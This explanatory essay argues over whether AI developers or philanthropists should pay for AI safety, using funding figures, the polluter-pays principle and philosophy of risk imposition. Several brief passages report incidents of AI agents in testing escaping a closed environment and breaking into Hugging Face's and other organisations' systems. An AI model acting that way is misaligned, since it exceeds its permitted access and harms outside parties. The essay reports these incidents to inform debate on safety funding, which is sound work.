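# Who Should Pay for AI Safety: Developers or Philanthropists?

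## Who pays for AI safety now, and what is the dispute about?

AI safety is research, testing, monitoring and policy work that aims to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Philanthropists, governments and developers pay for it. Developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general AI models, employ their own safety researchers. Outside these companies, much of the work depends on grants from charitable foundations.

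The dispute is about whether developers or philanthropists should pay for AI safety. Many people think a factory that pollutes a river should pay to keep it clean. Similarly, if developers wrongfully put the public at risk, it seems they should pay to reduce that risk. A donor who pays instead would then be covering the developers' costs with money that could have bought malaria nets.

### What philanthropists give

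The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small online grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses from public information, and the 2026 figures are mostly forecasts.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B |
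| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors; takes no money from major AI companies | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
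| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders | | about $7M | about $33M |
| Sum of the rows | | about $566M | about $1.85B |

The bottom row adds up the rows above it, so grants from one funder to another are counted twice. Manifund does not expect this to change the overall picture much. How Coefficient Giving's spending is counted matters more, because the organisation (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) makes up over half of each column. There are three possible totals for 2025. Coefficient Giving's public database lists $324 million in grants from its AI fund. The organisation put its commitments to technical safety, security and the training of new people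 at $351 million. The $409 million in the table combines the AI fund with a second fund for global catastrophic risks more generally.

The 2026 figure is looser still. The $1 billion is Coefficient Giving's budget for all the catastrophic risks it works on, of which AI is only one. By 1 November its database showed about $287 million for the year from the same two funds. The database omitted at least three AI grants worth about $240 million in total, the largest of which was $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. Counting only those known grants instead of the $1 billion, and leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its safety grants, lowers the 2026 total to about $1.1 billion. Charitable spending on AI safety therefore roughly doubled in a year on the strict count and more than tripled on the loose one.

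Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons for more donors to join it. First, Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, passes over some promising grants, for instance to certain conservative policy groups. Second, policy organisations do better with funders who suit their local politics, and many don't want a single source to supply most of their income, so a dollar from a new donor can let Good Ventures give about another dollar. Third, a field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's blind spots, and Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see the rising value of technical safety work. Fourth, it considers total funding too small for the danger. Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what Coefficient Giving estimates they gave to AI safety in 2024. That ratio implies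 $450–750 million for AI safety, which fits the 2025 sum in the table.

On this basis, Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could typically point them to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. This estimate comes from an organisation looking for partners, predates the growth of 2026, and compares safety grants only with other safety grants. All four reasons are for philanthropists deciding where to give, and none addresses whether developers owe the money.

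### What governments and developers spend

Public spending on AI safety is hard to total. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the fund stood at over £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the money, and Microsoft, Anthropic and several charitable funders also contributed, so the total overstates what taxpayers put in. It also excludes what the institute spends on its own staff, because the fund is for outside grants. Manifund notes that two US federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science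 Foundation, jointly offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on AI safety questions.

Developers disclose less, and they mostly report shares of computing power ("compute") rather than dollars. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and gave a first snapshot. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reported that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the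 company also concedes that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends mainly on human expertise.

In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it measures the extra compute used to watch models at work, while Anthropic's is a share of a research budget. Counting only research as safety would leave out OpenAI's monitoring altogether. Both figures are self-reported, but Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company track such figures, which would make its own easier to trust.

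Revenue and computing costs are better documented, at least for Anthropic, which filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. It made an operating loss of $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone and puts the company's commitments to buy computing in future at roughly $800 billion. At the third-quarter rate, the total that the philanthropists in the table expected to give in 2026 equals about ten days of Anthropic's revenue.

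Developers spend a meaningful amount on safety, and Anthropic may well be one of the larger funders of AI safety in the world. The 6% cannot be converted precisely into dollars, because the $8.95 billion pays for serving customers as well as for research. If the whole sum had gone to research, the safety share would be about $540 million for the half-year, which is a rough ceiling. If only a third had, the share would be about $180 million, excluding the salaries of safety staff. That is already more than all the funders in the table except Coefficient Giving gave in the whole of 2025. The argument over who should pay is about what developers leave undone, above all the work that outsiders do.

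The industry's direct gifts for that outside work have been modest. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, set up a safety fund of "$10 million+" in 2023 that now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund. The chipmaker Nvidia made the largest recent pledge, promising in October 2026 to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for safety and security research in the UK.

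### What the money buys

Some of this money funds research on making models reliable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on AI control, the design of safeguards that keep working even if a model tries to get round them. Theorem, which began as a nonprofit and is now a start-up, develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should. Coefficient Giving has supported both. A single research organisation can need tens of millions of dollars. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

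Outside testing is a further expense, and philanthropy pays for some of it. Coefficient Giving funded Percy Liang of Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tasks that testers use before a model's release to see how well it could carry out cyberattacks. It also funded LAB-Bench, which serves a similar purpose for biological risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a closed test environment broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, OpenAI brought in analysts from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises. Charitable money had helped pay for this capacity to investigate a developer's accident. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traced Redwood's budget to Coefficient Giving, which had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November.

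Policy work includes studies by think tanks such as RAND on how to prevent the theft of trained models, and public data from the research group Epoch AI on how fast AI is advancing. Foundations also pay to bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had taught over 4,500 professionals through its online courses by October 2025.

Much of this work produces what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can easily be kept from using, such as street lighting. A published method for catching a deceptive model is one, because every developer can adopt it, including those that paid nothing. The resulting drop in risk is a larger public good, since it protects even people who have never heard of the method. Markets tend to supply too few public goods because whoever pays bears the whole cost but gets only a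 small part of the benefit. Coefficient Giving makes this point about Epoch's data, which companies have little commercial reason to produce.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides a fixed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. More for safety means either worse service for customers or slower progress towards the next model. In the baseline calculation, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan chose and are not forecasts. The model matters here because it shows the company and its customers giving something up for a benefit that everybody shares. If one developer makes that sacrifice and its rivals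 do not, it also loses ground to them. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna gives the same reason for stepping in, describing "immense competitive pressure" to push the technology forward and a need for coordination across companies and countries.

Some safety work is not a public good, and developers have ordinary business reasons to fund it. Customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files. Security that protects a company's own secrets benefits that company first, and others cannot use a technique that a developer keeps to itself. The shortage should therefore be worst in work that is published, that slows a product down, or that might embarrass a company.

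Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, bases his case for charitable funding on this shortage. He told the news site Semafor that governments move too slowly to supply safeguards in time, and that one would not want the companies to regulate themselves. The Next Web summarises his view as philanthropy paying for public goods until regulators are ready. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

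According to the polluter-pays argument, charities are not responsible for funding AI safety just because it is a public good. Clean air is also a public good, but it is not the job of charities to buy filters for power stations, because the stations' owners made the filters necessary. The market's undersupply of safety means that someone must be made to pay for it, but does not determine who should.

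### The argument in five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers wrongfully expose other people to a risk of severe harm.
2. Those who wrongfully expose others to a risk owe the cost of reducing it.
3. Everyone else owes that cost only secondarily, when those who owe it first do not pay.
4. Donors who pay anyway may subsidise the wrong, because developers can then spend less on safety and carry on as before.
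5. AI safety therefore has a weaker claim on charitable money than aid to the world's poorest people has.

The word "secondarily" relies on a distinction between primary and secondary duties. Suppose a builder digs a trench across a pavement and goes home without covering it. The builder has the primary duty to cover the trench, so he ought to act first and bear the cost. A passer-by who notices the trench and has a spare board in her car may well have a duty to cover it herself. Her duty is secondary, meaning that it exists only because the builder failed in his. Even if she covers the trench, he still ought to have done the work, and she could fairly charge him for the board.

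In the argument, developers correspond to the builder and donors to the passers-by. The comparison holds only if developers have done something wrong, which takes more than creating a risk. Developers do not dispute the risk. Anthropic told prospective investors that AI systems may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. But surgeons and airlines also create risks, mostly for people who have agreed to them and expect to gain. The alleged wrong is risk imposition, which means exposing people to a chance of harm that they have not agreed to bear.

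The argument that developers should pay relies on the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever causes a harm or risk should bear the cost of preventing and controlling it. A developer might do the safety work itself, fund others to do it, or be compelled to contribute; Gan discusses recent proposals that would reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research. The principle determines who should bear the cost but not who should do the work, so a developer could owe the full cost of an inspection that it should not conduct itself.

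Unlike the other concerns, the worry about subsidy is a claim about how companies behave. If donors fund safety work, developers may stop paying for it themselves, leaving AI no safer than if donors had given nothing. Whether developers respond this way is an empirical question. Someone could reject the claim and still think it unfair that donors pay.

The conclusion also relies on an assumption missing from the five steps, that no identifiable party caused global poverty and owes the remedy. If a stranger had collapsed with a fever further along the same street, there would be no builder with a duty to act before the passer-by, who would simply be someone able to help. The argument treats global poverty like the fever and AI risk like the trench. If an identifiable party had also caused the poverty and owed the remedy, the contrast between the two causes would shrink.

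AI safety has a "weaker claim" than aid in the sense that if a dollar would do equal good in either, the donor has more reason to give it to aid. This doesn't mean that donors may ignore unaddressed dangers from AI, especially when those dangers could harm them too.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has to trade off spending on catastrophic risks against spending on global health. The Next Web reported that it expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving described that $1 billion allocation as a one-off increase. It also has a $1 billion budget for catastrophic risks. Both budgets come mainly from one couple's fortune, so money spent on one is not available for the other. Future budgets may depend much more on shares in AI companies, and Chen (2026), in *Open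 questions in AI safety grantmaking*, already asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in their value.

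## What does the polluter-pays principle require?

The polluter-pays principle first entered international policy as an economic rule, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972). Such recommendations have no legal force, though member governments expect one another to try to follow them. Philosophers later defended a stronger, moral principle, often called by the same name. The argument that developers owe money for AI safety depends on the moral principle. But the economic rule is more developed on an issue that matters for AI, how to charge for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

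### The economic rule

Suppose a paper mill empties its waste into a river and ruins the fishing downstream. The mill doesn't pay for the lost fish, so its paper sells for less than it costs to make, counting the damage, and customers buy too much of it. If the government orders the mill to treat its waste at its own expense, the price of paper rises to reflect the damage. This is the efficiency argument for the principle. The OECD also had a trade argument, which was that if one country's taxpayers bought treatment plants for their mills, those mills could undercut foreign competitors that had bought their own. The 1972 text therefore says that polluters should bear the expense of the prevention and control measures that public authorities decide on, and that governments should not reduce that expense with subsidies that significantly distort trade or investment.

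The rule allows a polluter to pass the cost on to its customers, as the OECD intended, so a developer that raised its prices to cover safety work would be doing nothing wrong. The OECD also accepted that cutting pollution beyond a certain level may not be worth the cost, so the rule does not aim for zero pollution. By analogy, developers would have to pay to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but not for every study that might help. The rule covers only measures that a public authority has decided on, so it does not cover much of the AI safety research that donors support, which no law requires.

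Thirty years later, the OECD reviewed the principle in *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002). The review notes that under the original definition, a polluter may not have to pay anyone anything, because it may only have to go without a subsidy. Paying also doesn't entitle a polluter to pollute, since it must both limit its pollution and cover the cost of doing so. By the same reasoning, a developer could not earn the right to release a dangerous model by endowing a research institute. According to the review, the principle at first covered only prevention and control. Governments later extended it to compensation, taxes and charges, and some legal texts now come close to including every cost that pollution causes. The original, narrow version is enough for the dispute over AI safety funding, which is about prevention.

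The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) widened the rule on subsidies. As a general rule, governments should now give polluters no help with the cost of pollution control, whether through "subsidies, tax advantages or other measures". The Recommendation allowed aid only for industries, areas or plants that would otherwise face severe difficulties, only for a transitional period fixed in advance, and only if it did not significantly distort trade. New plants had to meet even stricter conditions, presumably because their owners could plan for the expense before building.

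The 1974 text treats research more leniently. It says aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology is "not necessarily incompatible" with the principle. One reason, given in the OECD's 2002 review, is that subsidies can sometimes make up for the market's undersupply of things that benefit outsiders. Redwood Research's work on AI control is closer to developing new pollution-control technology than to installing it. By the OECD's reasoning, outside money for that kind of research is easier to defend than outside money for checking one company's product before launch.

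The OECD wrote both the general rule and the exception for governments, not charities. But the same economic reasoning applies to charities, because a grant that covers a polluter's costs keeps the polluter's prices too low whether the money comes from a treasury or a foundation.

### Paying before an accident

The polluter-pays principle can apply to sites that might cause damage as well as those that already have. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) extended it to "hazardous installations", which are fixed sites, such as some chemical plants, dangerous enough to justify precautions beyond their boundaries. Under clause 4, the operator pays for reasonable measures that authorities introduce before any accident in order to protect health or the environment, even if no accident ever happens. These measures can include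 safer equipment and emergency plans.

The 1989 text does not apply directly to AI. It covers fixed installations, excluding nuclear and military sites, and a model that runs on thousands of computers in several countries hardly fits that description. But the text shows that governments have long accepted the idea of charging a company for a risk even if no harm results, and its details suggest how such a charge could work.

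The operator has to pay only for "reasonable" precautions. Under clause 12, what is reasonable depends on the hazards at the time of the decision, the laws in force and the interests that need protection. Operators and authorities should also consult each other beforehand, so the operator has a say in the precautions but does not decide alone how much safety it must provide.

Authorities also have costs, such as inspectors and emergency crews. Clause 9 says the general public budget usually covers these, but it allows governments to charge dangerous sites special fees or taxes and spend the proceeds on prevention. Clause 10 allows higher fees to cover exceptional measures for a particular site, such as detailed inspections, as long as the measures are reasonable and directly connected with preventing or controlling accidents there. The OECD's introduction to the document is stricter than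 these clauses, stating that public funds should pay for neither the risk nor the consequences of accidental pollution. The clauses support the more modest conclusion that operators pay for safety at their own sites, and taxpayers pay for general preparedness unless the government decides to charge operators for that too. Similarly, an AI developer would pay for tests of its own models, including tests by outsiders, while a body like the UK's AI Security Institute could be funded by taxes, a levy, or both.

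Under the final part of Clause 10, a lack of laws on fees should not prevent authorities from meeting their responsibilities. For example, an inspector should still examine a leaking tank even if parliament has not yet passed a charge for inspections, and the question of who pays can be settled later.

Under clause 13, operators can also pool certain financial risks through insurance or a common fund and still comply with the principle. This would suit the AI industry, where nobody can predict whose model will cause a serious accident. Each developer would pay into the fund, so the money would still come from the companies that create the risk.

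Clause 14 permits exceptions where stringent safety measures are needed fast. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might use this clause to argue that outsiders should pay now because there is no time to make developers do so. The argument has some force, but the exception is narrow. Any aid must be limited and meet the 1974 conditions, including an end date fixed in advance. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is mostly open-ended, so to fit the clause it would need a plan for shifting the cost to developers.

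### "Clean up your own mess"

Under the economic rule, governments choose whom to charge for reasons that have little to do with who deserves to pay. According to the OECD's 2002 review, the European Commission chooses the "polluter" for efficiency or administrative convenience, so a product's manufacturer may have to pay for its disposal instead of the person who threw it away. The review also accepts that the most efficient solution can sometimes be for the victims to pay the polluter to stop. If philanthropists could reduce AI risk more cheaply than developers could, and if their grants did not distort prices or incentives, the economic rule would give no reason to object to their paying.

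In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue, a philosopher who writes on climate justice, gives a moral reading of the principle. He begins with a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, to clean up their own mess. The rule gives good incentives, since a child who has to tidy up learns not to make messes that aren't worth the work of cleaning up. Shue considers fairness at least as important. Somebody who enjoys the benefits of a mess and leaves others to deal with it gains at their expense, presumably without their consent. Shue argues that they can then demand that he carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the unfair advantage he took.

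Shue calls the OECD's rule "considerably weaker" than his own principle because it requires only that prices include future costs and does not address the past. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, uses "polluter pays" to cover past, present and future pollution, and so counts Shue as a supporter of the principle. Here they disagree more about what the term covers than about who owes what.

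Shue also appeals to equality, arguing that telling another person "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats that person as a servant. If he is right, there is something wrong with leaving donors to pay for AI safety, even when the donors do the work well and the developers spend no less as a result.

Shue was writing about damage that industrial countries had already done to the ozone layer and the climate, whereas the severe harms that people fear from AI have mostly not happened. Extending his principle to AI therefore requires a further premise, that exposing people to a danger already imposes a cost on them. The OECD's 1989 text does not provide that premise. It justifies charging in advance on grounds of safe operation and sound economics, and does not say that the neighbours of a well-run chemical plant have been wronged.

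The moral principle also needs a way to identify the polluter. This is easy when one factory poisons one well, but greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Caney therefore applies the principle to polluters as a group, with each paying in proportion to its contribution to the harm they cause together. He points out that a 2004 European Union directive on environmental liability rules out this collective version by requiring a link to a specific polluter. AI risk could be of either kind. Investigators could probably trace a rogue agent to the company that ran it, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Responsibility for the risk from a general race to build more powerful systems is harder to divide among the participants.

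In the climate case, Caney suggests that the polluters could be individuals who drive and fly, companies, states, or international institutions that promote growth. He expects that several of these are responsible. Developers might similarly share the cost of AI risk with chipmakers, business customers or the governments that encourage them. Developers would still owe their own share, and the existence of other polluters would not make a charity responsible for it.

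### When the polluter cannot fairly pay

Caney accepts the moral principle but thinks it leaves gaps. In 2005 he discussed polluters who are dead, who could not have known they were doing harm, or who are too poor to pay. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (2010), he added climate change that humans did not cause, and he adjusted the principle itself to deal with ignorance. These gaps are large for the climate but much smaller for the AI industry, whose members are alive, rich and aware of the danger.

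The polluter-pays principle is hard to apply to climate change because carbon emissions began to rise with the Industrial Revolution, and many of the people responsible are dead. By an estimate that Caney cites, about half of the carbon released from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 dates from before the mid-1970s. One could charge the countries or companies that outlived the polluters, but Caney doubts that it is fair to make today's members pay for decisions they had no part in. This problem barely arises with AI developers, which are young companies. The nearest equivalent is a developer that goes bankrupt after publishing a model anyone can download, since the model would still circulate with nobody left to charge. This is a reason to collect the money while developers still have it, through fees or a common fund of the sort the OECD describes.

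Philosophers disagree more about whether ignorance excuses a polluter from paying. Shue argues that a factory owner who could not have known what carbon dioxide does can fairly be held responsible for the damage, though it would be unfair to punish him by demanding double or triple damages. Caney replied in 2005 that if punishing such a person is unfair, it is unclear why giving him a large bill is any better. By 2010 Caney had settled on a compromise in which a polluter with a good excuse should pay, but only up to the amount he gained from the harmful activity. Under this rule, if walking on a certain patch of ground somehow hurt people on the other side of the world, a walker who could not have known this and gained nothing from it would owe nothing.

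Developers cannot claim to be unaware of the general danger, which Anthropic has described to its prospective investors, but they can say that they do not know how likely a catastrophe is. Caney considers a similar case, of people who had reason to think that their emissions might change the climate but did not know that they would. He thinks it intuitively wrong to charge them as much as people who knew, and finds "no obvious answer" to how much less they should pay. This difficulty would be serious if developers were being charged for damages, but it is smaller when they are charged for prevention, because precautions are meant for uncertain dangers. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, should buy a safety valve even without knowing whether a pipe will burst.

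Caney argues that polluters should be excused from paying if it would push them below a decent standard of living. He opposes applying the principle strictly to China, which emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States in 2006 but only 4.7 tonnes per person, compared with 19.3 for Americans. But in his 2005 article, he concludes that a poor country that pollutes and later becomes rich for unrelated reasons should then pay for its earlier pollution. A start-up that could not afford safety research in its first year might likewise owe that research later. Caney's exemption protects a standard of living, which a company does not have. Anthropic could point to its operating loss, but a larger safety budget would not leave anyone short of food.

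### Who pays the rest?

Caney uses the ability-to-pay principle, which places the cost on those who can best afford it, for the harm that the polluter-pays principle does not cover. He calls this harm the "Remainder". It consists of climate change due to earlier generations, natural causes and the legitimate emissions of the poor. He argues that the wealthier people are, the more they should pay for it, and that those whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more than those who came by it fairly.

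The obvious objection is that the rich did not cause the Remainder either. Caney replies that someone innocent will bear this burden whatever happens. If the rich don't pay, either the poor will pay or the victims will suffer the damage, and they are not at fault any more than the rich are. Of the three groups, the rich can carry the burden with the least sacrifice. He adds that most people already accept duties of this kind, such as the duty to help someone at their table who suddenly falls ill. (A further proposal, the beneficiary-pays principle, would charge those who gained from the harmful activity even if they had no part in it.)

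Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, agrees with Caney that more than one principle is needed but objects to how Caney combines them. He argues that Caney's rule charges polluters above the poverty line the same amount per tonne of emissions, whether they are heating a home in a very cold country or driving a powerful car for pleasure. He also argues that the rule leaves out injustices unrelated to climate, so a man who built wind turbines with Nazi gold could owe less than a decent person who pollutes moderately. Knight's strongest objection is that exempting the poor gives them a licence to pollute. Someone just below the threshold could burn coal instead of slightly more expensive clean energy and owe nothing, even if the smoke harmed people who were equally poor.

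Caney replied in correspondence that the poor are entitled to the emissions they need to be able to reach a decent standard of living, and are responsible for how they use them. Knight considers this a revision of Caney's published view, and still too generous when the small saving on coal is what lifts a person to that standard. His point about incentives is a good one and applies to AI, because a rule that excused small developers from safety costs would reward companies for staying just under the limit, however dangerous their models were.

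In place of Caney's two-stage rule, Knight would divide costs in whatever way best combines three aims: raising people's overall level of advantage, helping the worst off, and rewarding responsible choices. This handles his examples well, but it weakens the priority on charging polluters, which the AI argument depends on. Under Caney's rule, nobody else owes anything until the polluters who can afford to pay have been charged. Knight treats having caused the problem as one consideration among several. A reckless developer would still tend to pay more than a careful one, since it chose worse, but Knight's account could favour charging a billionaire donor first if that did more good overall. The claim that outsiders owe the cost only secondarily therefore needs something like Caney's ordering.

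Even with that ordering, ability to pay may not lead a donor to AI safety. In *Compensation Duties* (2023), Mintz-Woo describes the principle as a backstop when the other principles fail, then raises an objection to it. If the wealthy have a duty to remedy problems because they can, they should presumably start with the worst problems that nobody is addressing, or the easiest ones to fix, which might be global poverty or cheap medical treatment instead of climate change. A foundation that funded AI safety merely because it was rich would face the same objection.

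### The polluter who refuses

The hardest case for AI safety funding is a company that caused the risk, knows about it, and can afford to reduce it, but does not. A private bystander will find little guidance on this case from the OECD or in Caney's 2010 account. The OECD expects public authorities to act even when they cannot yet charge anyone, but that responsibility comes with their office, and after an accident they can often recover the cost of control measures from the operator. A charity holds no such office and has no similar power to charge a developer.

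Shue's remark about servants explains why a donor might resent paying, but it doesn't show that the donor should refuse, since most of the people in danger did not create that danger. Caney assigns the Remainder to the wealthy, and all three parts of it are harms for which no living polluter can fairly be charged. A polluter's share therefore doesn't become part of the Remainder when the polluter refuses to pay. A rich developer that refuses still owes the whole amount under Caney's first principle, and his second principle does not yet require anyone else to cover it.

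## Do AI developers meet the conditions for owing the cost?

Developers owe the cost under the polluter-pays principle only if they count as polluters. The first step of the argument is that they do, but it is difficult to show that they impose risk "wrongfully". Almost nobody thinks driving to work is wrong, even though it exposes strangers to a small chance of death.

### When is it wrong to put others at risk?

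Many philosophers accept a right against risk as well as a right against harm, according to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), but defining the right against risk precisely leads to puzzles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson points out that a rule against doing anything that raises another person's chance of being killed would forbid driving a car in a town where other people live.

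Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways around it and finds serious practical problems with both. One is a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate anyone's rights. The other lets people infringe the right but makes them owe compensation whenever they do. Hansson adds an objection to thresholds from Robert Nozick, who noted that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, which makes it hard to see why imposing a tiny risk would not.

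Adding up the expected harm does not settle the matter either. If we had to expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each, this method would have us expose the one person, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 instead of 1. That seems unfair to that person.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. One such consideration is that people exchange risks. Ann may drive past Bob's house because Bob may drive past hers. In a complex society people exchange many kinds of risks and benefits, so Hansson would accept a risk if it belongs to an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

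The legal philosopher John Oberdiek reaches a similar view in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He considers a risk permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, given what the activity does for and to each person. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for the law journal Jotwell, wishes Oberdiek had said more precisely where the limit lies.

On these accounts, a developer wrongs people if it exposes them to a risk it could have foreseen, without their consent and without sufficient justification.

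### Causing and foreseeing the risk

Besides the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its own models had breached other organisations during tests. The developers built and ran these systems themselves, so no criminal had to misuse a model. The breaches show that developers already expose outsiders to harm, but the damage was far too small to show how likely a catastrophe is.

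If a developer releases a model that makes it easier to attack hospitals, it helps to cause the risk of such attacks, even though the criminals who use the model to carry them out also cause the harm.

Oberdiek rejects two simple tests for what counts as foreseeing a risk. The first considers only the developer's own beliefs, which would let a company escape responsibility by ignoring the evidence. The second considers only the true frequency of accidents, but that depends on how one describes the event. Simons illustrates this with a railway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train. An injury far along the platform seems almost impossible unless the description mentions that the passenger is carrying dynamite. Similarly, the Hugging Face breach looks like a freak accident if one calls the activity "software testing", but much less surprising if one calls it "running agents that can break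 into computers".

Oberdiek therefore asks what a reasonable person would have believed after a reasonable effort to find out. Developers have trouble pleading ignorance by this standard. Anthropic warned prospective investors of catastrophic risks in a filing. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that the company had thought of one. In 2023, well before that filing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation of AI was "essential". Pringle (2024) reports in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to oil companies* that Altman also favoured internal and external testing before release.

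### Is anyone wronged if nothing happens?

Shue's rule about cleaning up one's own mess does not obviously cover harm that may never occur. Oberdiek's theory would fill this gap, because he argues that a risk can wrong people even if it never harms them, by taking away safe options. A drunk driver is like someone who lays a trap on a path, so that walking there is no longer a safe option, even for a walker who doesn't know about the trap.

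Simons doubts that lost options are the real problem. He imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does. The patient's choices are no more dangerous than before, yet the surgeon has clearly done something terrible to him. The simpler explanation of why it is terrible is that the sponge might kill him.

The argument for developers paying holds on either view, because both give people a claim to reasonable precautions before an accident. The disagreement matters more when a developer skips its safety work and no accident follows. Oberdiek could say that it wronged the public anyway, while someone who cares only about physical harm would find it harder to explain what the developer still owes.

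### The people who never agreed

Customers accept a developer's terms of use, though few read them. People who have never used AI have not accepted any terms, and Hugging Face did not agree to bear the risk of a break-in. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people with no say over an AI system depend on those who do, and so are in danger of being dominated by them. The paper holds the decision-makers ethically responsible for the risks their decisions impose.

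A lack of consent cannot by itself make a risk wrong. Hansson notes that if everyone had to consent, each resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Hansson thinks this is of little use in judging real risks, because the uncertainties people face in life are of a different kind.

Public permission might partly substitute for consent. Altman told the Senate he wanted licences for AI systems above a certain capability. A developer that held one could say that elected representatives had accepted the risk for their citizens, but people in other countries would still have had no vote. Since developers lack full consent, they need a good justification, which they may or may not have.

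### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Developers can reply that AI will bring benefits, such as new medicines and cheap expert advice, that are large enough to justify the danger and will reach nearly everyone. Oberdiek's theory supports this reply. He considers Amish farmers, who reject modern transport and so gain nothing from the cars that endanger them. In his view they still cannot reasonably object, because they benefit from a general permission to take risks of that size for benefits of that size. By the same reasoning, people could not object to AI merely because they never use it.

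The reply is weaker for the most serious dangers. Oberdiek's general permission covers activities with the same risk profile, and hardly anything a farmer does carries even a tiny chance of killing much of humanity, so he does not need a permission broad enough to cover such risks.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses another case in which some people benefit while others bear the risk. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people on the ground. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be hurt. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

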